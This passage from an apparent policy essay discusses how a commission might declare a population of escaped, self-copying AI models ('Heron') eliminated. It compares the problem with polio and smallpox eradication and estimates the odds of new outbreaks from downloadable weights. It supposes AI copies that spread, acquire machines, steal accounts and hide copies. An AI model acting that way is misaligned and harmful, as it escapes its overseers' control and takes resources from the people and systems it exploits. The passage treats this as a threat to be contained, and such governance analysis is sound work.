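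This separates a missed copy from a new arrival and gives readers a cause they can check. The commission should then appoint outside reviewers within three months, excluding anyone who signed the declaration. The polio programme waited more than seven years to commission its evaluation, and one of the two evaluators had praised the change. Even so, the draft that the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI, 2024) published for comment called the change an "unqualified failure". The final version dropped "unqualified" but kept "failure". GPEI publicly welcomed the evaluation in *OPV Cessation*.

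### Declarations about openly available weights

Because Heron's weights would remain available to download, someone could start another outbreak the day after the declaration. The new copies might behave like the old ones, and few members of the public would care that the commission had classed them as a separate incident. On this view, declaring the old population eliminated achieves very little.

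Smallpox eradication has a milder version of this problem. In 2017 scientists made live horsepox virus from its genetic sequence, and *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* warns that somebody could do the same with smallpox. That possibility does not make the 1980 declaration of eradication false. But building a virus takes a laboratory and rare skills, while starting a downloaded model needs only suitable hardware, so new AI outbreaks could be much more frequent than new smallpox outbreaks.

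A declaration concerns what the old population had built up. Over months, it may have acquired thousands of machines, stolen accounts and hidden copies. A fresh release starts with none of these, and many of the security flaws that the old copies used would have been fixed. Restrictions imposed to remove an established population need not continue just because someone could start a new one. Ordinary security measures and monitoring would have to deal with that permanent risk, at a burden the public could bear indefinitely.

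This reply works only if new outbreaks are fairly rare. Thirteen clean searches, one every two weeks, take about six months. If new outbreaks began at random, averaging one a year, the chance of completing those searches without another outbreak would be e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%. At four a year, it would be e⁻², or about 14%. At that rate, the commission could still certify that the Heron population was gone, but governments would probably need to keep the same restrictions for the next outbreak. Regular reports on how many copies were running, and whether the number was falling, would then be more useful than a series of declarations.
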